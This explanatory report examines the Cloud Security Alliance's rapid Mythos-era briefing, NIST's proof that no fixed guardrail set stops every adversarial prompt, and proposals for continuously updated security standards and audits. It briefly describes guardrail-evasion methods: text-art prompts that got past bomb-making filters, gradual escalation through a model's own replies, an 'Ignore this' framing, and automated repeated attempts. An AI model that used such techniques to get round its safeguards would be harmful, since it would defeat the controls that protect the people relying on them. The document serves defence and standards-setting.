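| 12 months | Create a "VulnOps" team | Next 6 months | New |
| Ongoing | Have AI agents review the company's code | This week | New |
| Ongoing | Require security staff to use AI agents | This week | New |

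A VulnOps team would continuously search for unknown flaws in all the software a company uses and fix them with as much automation as possible. Evron, Schneier and Heather Adkins, Google's CISO, had proposed the idea in October 2025, so even this part of the advice predated Mythos.

Most of the other actions are familiar. The section on hardening recommends dividing networks into zones, using logins that resist phishing, and limiting which outside addresses a company's computers can contact. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, that last measure blocked every public exploit of the flaw in the logging tool Log4j. Lee says he pushed hardest to describe each risk as an existing one that was accelerating, because a security team would then adjust its deadlines instead of starting again. This fits the view that the fundamentals last while the details of controls go out of date.

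The order of the new actions is more questionable. The lead authors describe AI agents as privileged, "insecure by default" and outside existing controls, yet they tell companies to require agents this week and allow 45 days to secure them. They do ask for security controls and human oversight from the start, and for limits on what an agent can do before it works near live systems. But a manager who reads only the dates could give agents wide access for six weeks before anyone secures them. The table could have started with agents that review a copy of the code and can't change or send anything, which carry much less risk.

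### What three days left out

The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Research Lifecycle* (2026) sets out how the organisation normally produces a publication.

| Stage | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Proposal | 1–4 months |
| Approval of the plan | 1–4 months |
| Research and drafting | 4–12 months |
| Peer review | 1–3 months |
| Editing and publication | 1 month |

The stages take 8 to 24 months in total. If the Alliance had started on 7 April and completed every stage in the shortest time, it would have published around 7 December 2026, after many of the events the briefing was meant to prepare people for.

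Normally, advisory groups assess the plan before anyone writes, the public can comment on a draft, and the writers spend at least a week working through the comments. That week is more than twice as long as it took to draft the whole briefing. The CISOs' comments replaced some of this review, but the text was still changing while the CISOs commented, and few of them can have read the finished version before its release.

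The briefing was written so quickly that it contains contradictions a copy editor would probably have caught, and they are still in the later release. It gives the time attackers need to exploit a flaw as "hours" in one passage, "minutes" in another and less than a day in a third. It says long-term goals should be at most a quarter away, but five of its eleven actions have deadlines of six or twelve months. Lee reports that the team added the action on updating risk models late, after noticing that the register listed outdated risk models as a risk but no action dealt with it.

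A more serious problem is the talking point in which a CISO tells the board that the recommended changes "will return risk to pre-Mythos levels". The briefing contains no evidence for this and elsewhere describes the acceleration as permanent. A reviewer with a few weeks might have asked how anyone would measure such a return.

Commercial interests also had less scrutiny than in the Alliance's normal process, which gives people outside the writing team more time to object. The briefing's first action recommends several tools by name, including OpenAnt from Evron's own company, Knostic, whose post about the briefing ends by promoting its products for protecting agents. The tools may well be good, and the normal process isn't free of commercial interests either, since staff look for sponsors during peer review.

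After publication, cablepull's *Draft review comments*, posted on a personal site, objected that much of the wording assumes a company controls its own engineering, purchasing and incident response. Many smaller companies pay outside providers for this work and can't order a provider's staff to start on Monday. The reviewers SANS names mostly work for large organisations, which may explain why the problem wasn't corrected over the weekend.

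### The revision of 1 May

The Alliance published a revision on 1 May, less than three weeks after the first release. The writers added recent events, including Mozilla's report that Mythos had helped it find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Only three of those merited an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so a large count can exaggerate the danger. The writers also reworded some passages, including a sentence Lee quotes from the April text about security teams facing more vulnerabilities and more code, which now also mentions a growing number of systems to attack.

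The risk register and the table of actions are still marked as drafts. Lee promised that updates would continue, but the briefing has no schedule for them, and parts of it are now out of date. For example, the register uses OWASP's 2025 numbers and links unprotected agents to LLM06, which is a different risk in the August edition. A legend at the end names the edition, so a careful reader can still find the right risk.

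### Expectations and events by December 2026

The lead authors warned that other leading models might match Mythos's hacking abilities within months, and this has happened. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the small, weakly defended test network of Britain's AI Security Institute. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into a much harder network in every completed run. Nobody was defending that network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

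The briefing suggested that open-weight models, which anyone can download, might catch up in six months to a year. Epoch AI's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) would put the best of them in mid-October roughly where closed models stood in March or April. The forecast looks about right, although a general estimate of the gap doesn't prove that a downloadable model can do everything Mythos did.

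The flood of reported flaws also came. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) puts the year's total above 100,000 by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, the same share as before, so the number exploited has also roughly doubled, from about 700 to 1,400. Most of the extra reports, however, have not led to known attacks. The May release had allowed for this in an appendix, which noted that faster exploitation had not yet caused a proportional rise in damage, and that many of the worst recent incidents began with stolen passwords, deception or compromised suppliers.

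Companies were right to prepare for more patches. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026) describes a month in which Microsoft fixed more flaws than in any previous full year. But many other products had no patch to install. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public list, which had 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4 percent of the total, and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. The lead authors had worried that the CVE system would not cope with the volume, but fixing the flaws seems to have been the bigger bottleneck. Their advice on isolating systems that a company can't patch may therefore have been more useful than their advice on patching quickly.

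The briefing gives August 2026 as the date for new European cybersecurity requirements, and SANS repeated this as a key finding. Legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July, so a CISO who relied on the risk register in September would have been working to a deadline that no longer applied.

### Rapid notes drafted with AI

The Cloud Security Alliance has gone further with its rapid research notes, where it tells readers that the text was produced with AI assistance and has not had official review.

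Research and drafting take half of the usual 8 to 24 months, so even if AI made both instant, approval, review and editing would still take 4 to 12 months. A note published within days must skip most of those stages too. People can draft in three days when they have to, as the April briefing shows, but AI lets a small staff do this repeatedly without asking 60 experts to give up a weekend each time.

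The May release describes what happened when the volunteers who maintain open-source software had to check AI-written bug reports. Reports to the maintainers of Linux rose from two a week to ten, and at first most described flaws that didn't exist. The curl project, which makes a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying rewards for bug reports because so many were false. Both projects later said the reports had improved greatly, and the Linux reports now all describe real bugs.

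Those maintainers could test each report against the code, but someone reading a note on how to secure an agent usually can't test the advice as easily, and may learn only after an attack that a recommended setting is useless. The notes are safest when they point readers to material they can check, such as a supplier's warning or a researcher's demonstration.

The same readers also have more publications to choose from. Lee added a final row about hype and confusion to the risk register because security chiefs could use up their attention on poor material and miss the changes that mattered. He admits the irony of putting this in another document about AI.

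### Citing an emergency text as a standard

In May 2026, weeks after the briefing appeared, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026) recommended that the city keep its surveillance technology up to date and install patches "in a timely manner". A footnote cites the briefing, attached as an exhibit, for an analysis of coming threats. This use is reasonable, because the recommendation makes sense without the footnote and the exhibit preserves the text the board relied on. But a paper with draft tables is now in an official record, where later readers may mistake it for settled guidance.

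The lead authors themselves encouraged some legal use of the briefing. They argue that cheap AI scanning raises the standard of reasonable care, and that boards may have to explain why they didn't use it. A plaintiff could cite the list of well-known contributors in support, although the contributors speak only for themselves. The Alliance's name may cause more confusion than the contributors' names, because the Alliance also publishes a control catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix.

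The briefing helps a company decide what to do first. Lee designed the actions so that a CISO could hand one to an engineering manager, who would know how to begin. To answer one of the ten questions, the company gives a real example of its fastest security change to a live system in the past year. The answer can show within minutes whether a plan for rapid patching is realistic.

An auditor needs requirements that a company can pass or fail, and the briefing's actions don't provide them. For example, companies should automate their response to attacks "to the degree possible", which sets no threshold. The lead authors concede that their timetable may be unrealistic for some organisations. They also note that the advice to patch faster conflicts with the advice to wait before installing updates in case an attacker has tampered with them. The briefing leaves the balance to each company, so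 two companies could do opposite things and both claim to follow it.

A company can turn the advice into its own controls, such as a 72-hour limit for critical patches on internet-connected systems and a longer wait for new versions of open-source packages. An auditor can check those controls without citing the briefing. The briefing's licence allows only non-commercial use, which gives audit firms another reason not to build a paid service directly on its text.

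## NIST's proof about fixed guardrails and the case for requiring continuous updating

A 72-hour limit for critical patches stays useful when the next flaw is unknown, because it sets how fast a company must act, whatever the flaw. A filter that blocks known attacks lacks this advantage. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST and the lead author of its 2025 attack taxonomy, argues on mathematical grounds that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every attack. Vassilev published the argument in IEEE Security & Privacy on 14 May 2026, five months after a first version appeared online.

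### The theorem and its terms

Vassilev starts with an organisation that runs a language model and has a policy on which prompts the model accepts. He calls everything the policy forbids "out-of-policy speech". The system is aligned if it processes acceptable prompts and blocks the rest, and secure if attackers can't force it to do otherwise. His definition of guardrails includes filters on training data, safety training, programs that check inputs and outputs, and monitoring.

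Vassilev treats all of these as checkers. A checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and confirms the statement only if it is true and the proof establishes it. The main theorem is that for any checker, there is a true statement about the prompts a policy forbids that the checker can't confirm, whatever proof it receives. Vassilev concludes that for any policy, some prompts will evade it. NIST's version of the conclusion is that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

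The argument comes from mathematical logic. In the early twentieth century, several mathematicians hoped to derive all of mathematics from a small set of starting statements, called axioms. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that this was impossible. If a finite set of axioms is consistent and covers ordinary arithmetic, some true statements remain that nobody can prove from it. Adding one of them as a new axiom leaves others unproved. Vassilev relies on a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs. It has five steps:

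1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose someone had a complete, finite list. Take the longest prompt on it and put a harmless question in front, followed by "Ignore this." The model skips the question and processes the rest, so the result is a forbidden prompt too long to be on the list.
2. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that prints this prompt is more than n bits long". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
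3. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first. It prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
4. This search program is short, because only the number n gets longer as n grows. If n is a million, writing it takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is 10,020.
5. Suppose the program did print a prompt. Then 10,020 bits would have been enough to print something that, according to an accepted proof, needs more than a million. That is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

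The same contradiction appears in the phrase "the smallest whole number that nobody can describe in under twenty words", which describes that number in twelve.

Real models limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev gives a second theorem for this case. Someone could in principle test every prompt, but there are far too many. There are about 10^143 prompts of exactly 100 characters using only lower-case letters and spaces, and current models accept prompts thousands of times longer.

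### From an unprovable statement to a successful attack

The five steps prove a result about the programs that print a prompt. Vassilev then takes a single sentence to move from that result to the claim that a filter would let the prompt through, which the steps don't show.

A simple case shows that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Suppose a ticket office's chatbot accepts ten fixed questions and rejects everything else. Its policy forbids infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, and there are true statements about those prompts that no checker can prove. The filter still blocks every forbidden prompt, because it only has to compare each prompt with the ten accepted questions.

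Vassilev's conclusion assumes that the system accepts open-ended language and that no filter can reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones. There is good evidence for this assumption. Vassilev mentions an attack that used pictures made of text characters to get past guardrails on bomb-making, and another that escalates gradually by referring back to the model's own replies. He also cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) reports research in which filters for prompt injection did little better than chance against attacks that manipulate the context of a request. The case against relying on a fixed filter therefore depends more on experiments like these than on Gödel.

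A related theorem is clearer about what fixed rules can still do. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which ones may run. If every approval needs evidence that a machine can check, no rulebook can approve every program that never performs a forbidden action without also approving some that do. The gatekeeper can still approve a narrower class of programs that it can check. The verifier for eBPF, a technology for adding programs to the core of an operating system, does this by rejecting anything it can't prove safe.

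A checkable list also rejects some safe programs. In Pérez-Acle's tests on very small models of programs, the simplest such list admitted 71.9 percent of the safe ones when the models had three states, but only 47.3 percent when they had five. A company can therefore have a fixed guardrail that holds, like the ticket office's, if it accepts that the system will refuse a lot of legitimate work. Most companies that buy language models want a system that rarely does so.

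### What the theorem leaves open

Even if some prompt always gets through, what matters to a defender is how hard it is to find, and the search could take anywhere from a minute to a century. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) says that finding the prompt is "the only requirement", but Vassilev points out that the proof does not show attackers how to find it.

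The theorem doesn't involve time either, so it can't show how quickly a guardrail loses its effect or whether quarterly updates are better than yearly ones. It applies equally to old and updated guardrails. Vassilev therefore argues for updating on separate, practical grounds, saying that a prompt that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones, which makes the attacker's task harder. He says only that this approach "may be effective". To choose an update interval, a publisher would need measurements, such as how long skilled testers take to get past a filter one month, three months and a year after its last update.

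The theorem concerns rules that a running system applies to prompts, not published guidance. Advice that companies should give agents few powers doesn't become wrong because a new prompt defeats a filter, so the case for frequent new editions of guidance needs separate evidence.

Pérez-Acle's simulations show why ordinary testing can be misleading. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6 percent performed the forbidden action, and a test that watched the first 128 steps caught every one of these. But every gatekeeper failed against programs written to defeat it, unless it ran them for essentially the whole time allowed. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that random programs are a poor stand-in for the code that real agents write, but attackers do write their prompts to defeat particular defences. A low failure rate in everyday use is therefore weak evidence of how a company's guardrails will perform under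 attack.

There seems to be no published critique of Vassilev's proof, and the reactions have been supportive. In *NIST Published The Mathematical Proof Of My AI Security Work*, Cox (2026), a consultant, says the proof confirms four years of Cox's work and leaves continuous monitoring as the only viable defence. Cox sells training based on that approach. Cox also dismisses AI red-teaming as "security theater", partly because attackers can reuse published test prompts with only slight changes. A red team can avoid that problem by keeping its prompts private.

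Großmann agrees that safety requires continuous adaptation and can't come from verifying a model once, but also notes that worst-case results don't mean every restricted system is hard to verify. That caveat applies to the ticket office's chatbot.

### Red teams, updates and limits on damage

NIST recommends three kinds of continuing work. Red teams search for new adversarial prompts so that the organisation finds them before attackers do. Developers update the guardrails to cover what the red teams find. Since some attacks will still succeed, the organisation also limits the damage an attack can do and prepares to recover quickly.

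Vassilev describes the goal as making new exploits cost more to find than attackers can afford. This has often been the case in conventional software, where unknown flaws were so hard to find that the search could take a government's resources. He also warns that once attackers have an exploit for one company's system, they soon use it on others with the same weakness. They can then spread the cost of the search over many victims, so they may still attack a target that wouldn't be worth the cost by itself.

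In the 2025 finding mentioned earlier, attackers with ten attempts succeeded about half the time. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, its chance of success would be about 6.7 percent. If an update halved that chance, attackers would need about twenty attempts, instead of ten, to succeed half the time. A person typing prompts by hand might give up, but a program can easily send thousands. Better filters are therefore unlikely to make attacks impractical unless the system also detects repeated attempts and cuts off the account making them.

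For agents, limits on damage such as the rule of two are more dependable because they hold no matter how an attacker words the prompt. But they do little when the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon, which is the kind of case Vassilev mainly discusses. So the owner of a public chatbot depends more on updated filters, while a company using an agent for office work can do more by restricting its permissions.

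NIST's announcement gives no numbers for how large a red team should be, how soon an update should follow a discovery, or how fast a system should recover. People who write standards and contracts would have to set them.

### Requiring a process

*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026 by authors from RAND, the security company Irregular and other organisations, proposes ways to keep standards current. It says that standards should provide for regular review, and that the bodies that write them should stay in contact with developers, researchers and the staff who encounter new attacks. Standards should also tell organisations how to handle threats that no current requirement covers. For these threats, the agenda recommends making decisions based on risk, because a rigid checklist becomes obsolete as threats change.

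The priorities come from more than 20 experts. The team interviewed senior figures in AI and security, then held a workshop where 14 participants refined and scored the proposals. Seven more experts judged how difficult each proposal would be to carry out. The team used the scores to make two lists, one for importance and one for cost-effectiveness, which weighs importance against the effort required and how much work is already under way.

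For cost-effectiveness, a shared resource hub (a curated open collection of trusted tools, guidance and teaching material) ranked first, security standards seventh and a standard taxonomy ninth. None of the three was among the ten most important priorities, so they ranked well partly because they are relatively easy or neglected. Small differences in rank mean little because so few people did the scoring. The experts chose only the topics, and individual authors wrote the detailed recommendations, including those on review and uncovered threats, from their own knowledge and research.

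Some of those authors could profit from the advice. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits, and two of the three co-founded it and own shares. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Red-teaming specifications ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and audit protocols ranked seventh for importance. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. The agenda discloses all this, and RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias. The disclosure does not link the hub, which ranked first, to either company's business.

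A hub would soon contain outdated items, as the AI Exchange's reference list does. Each item would need the date an editor last checked it, and each obsolete item would need a deprecation mark (a label that names its replacement). MITRE already adds such a mark when it revokes an entry in ATT&CK. A review date helps even if editors miss a review, because readers can see that nobody has checked the item since.

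The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix turns a duty to review into controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), written for companies that build products on top of AI models, has several triggers in its section on audits:

- **Time:** companies review their audit policies and commission an independent assessment at least once a year.
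- **Change:** they repeat both after significant changes, and a new model or new regulation can trigger an extra assessment.
- **Events:** a security incident or an emerging risk can also trigger one.

With only the yearly minimum, the next review would come six months after a new attack appeared, on average. If the company also introduced a new model every quarter and reviewed its system each time, the average delay would fall to about six weeks. But a company that changes nothing in its system can still become vulnerable when someone publishes a new attack. Only the trigger for emerging risks covers that case, and two companies could easily disagree about when a risk has emerged.

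A contract could be more specific and require a supplier to decide within 14 days whether a newly published attack affects its agents, then put a safeguard in place within another 30. If the supplier missed the second deadline, it would have to switch off the affected tool until the safeguard was ready. This requirement matters most for attacks that no standard covers yet, because the supplier can safely switch off a tool before anyone has written advice. The 14 days should start with the first public disclosure or a warning from a supplier. If they started with an entry in ATLAS, a company could have waited ten months before considering tool poisoning.

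### Checking that the process works

The obvious objection is that a company can follow a process on paper without becoming more secure. Its security committee could meet every quarter, record that no changes were needed and pass the audit. The Cloud Security Alliance requires companies to "establish, document, approve, communicate, apply, evaluate and maintain" their audit policies. An auditor can confirm the documents, approvals and emails from a desk, and may be tempted to check nothing else.

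The matrix does ask for more than paperwork. After fixing a problem, a company should test the repair, for example by red-teaming, and keep test results from before and after the fix. *AI Security Priorities* likewise warns against compliance that brings no real security. It recommends requirements that an auditor can measure, such as how quickly a monitoring system detects an attack and how often it raises a false alarm. An auditor could combine several measures, since each has weaknesses.

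| Measure | What the auditor does | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from disclosure to fix | Picks published attacks and compares their dates with the company's change records | The company starts counting when it noticed the attack |
| Success rate of attacks | Has an outside team make a fixed number of attempts before and after an update | Developers have tuned the filter to familiar test prompts |
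| Legitimate requests blocked | Sends a sample of ordinary requests | The sample is easier than real work |
| Effort needed for a first success | Records the hours and computing costs of a red team | An unskilled team makes the system look strong |
| Time to contain an agent | Runs an unannounced drill and times how long staff take to cut off its access | Staff have practised only that scenario |

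Time from disclosure to fix is the measure that most closely matches the problem of outdated guidance, but it needs careful definition. A company that fixes nine attacks in ten days each and leaves another open for 200 days can truthfully report an average repair time of ten days, because the average covers only finished repairs. The auditor should therefore choose the attacks and include the open ones in the count.

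It is also hard to tell when someone has fixed a prompt injection. Blocking the published wording takes minutes but may achieve almost nothing, since an attacker can rephrase it. A better test is whether close variants still work and, if so, what they could make the agent do. Testers should also count how many legitimate requests the fix blocks, because a filter that rejects everything would stop every attack.

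Pérez-Acle's advice on writing rules for programs is useful here, although the theorem behind it doesn't cover companies. A finite record can establish that a program did something specific, such as publishing a signed statement before acting, but not that it will never do something or, in general, that it will always respond eventually. An auditor can therefore verify that "the supplier tested the agent against these 12 attacks on 3 November and kept the results", but can't establish from such a record that "the agent resists prompt injection".

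Deadlines help for the same reason. A company that promises to fix problems eventually can always say it is still working on them, but if it promises to fix them within 30 days, it has either kept or broken that promise by day 31. The EU's Code of Practice uses both kinds of wording. The phrase "without undue delay" is open to argument, but companies have a fixed limit of five business days to send the AI Office an updated framework.

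NIST concedes that all this testing costs money. A small firm that rents a model cannot retrain it or afford a permanent red team. An auditor would learn more about such a firm by asking how quickly it can remove an agent's access to email or customer records, a step the firm can take itself, and by asking the model's supplier for the results of the attack tests.
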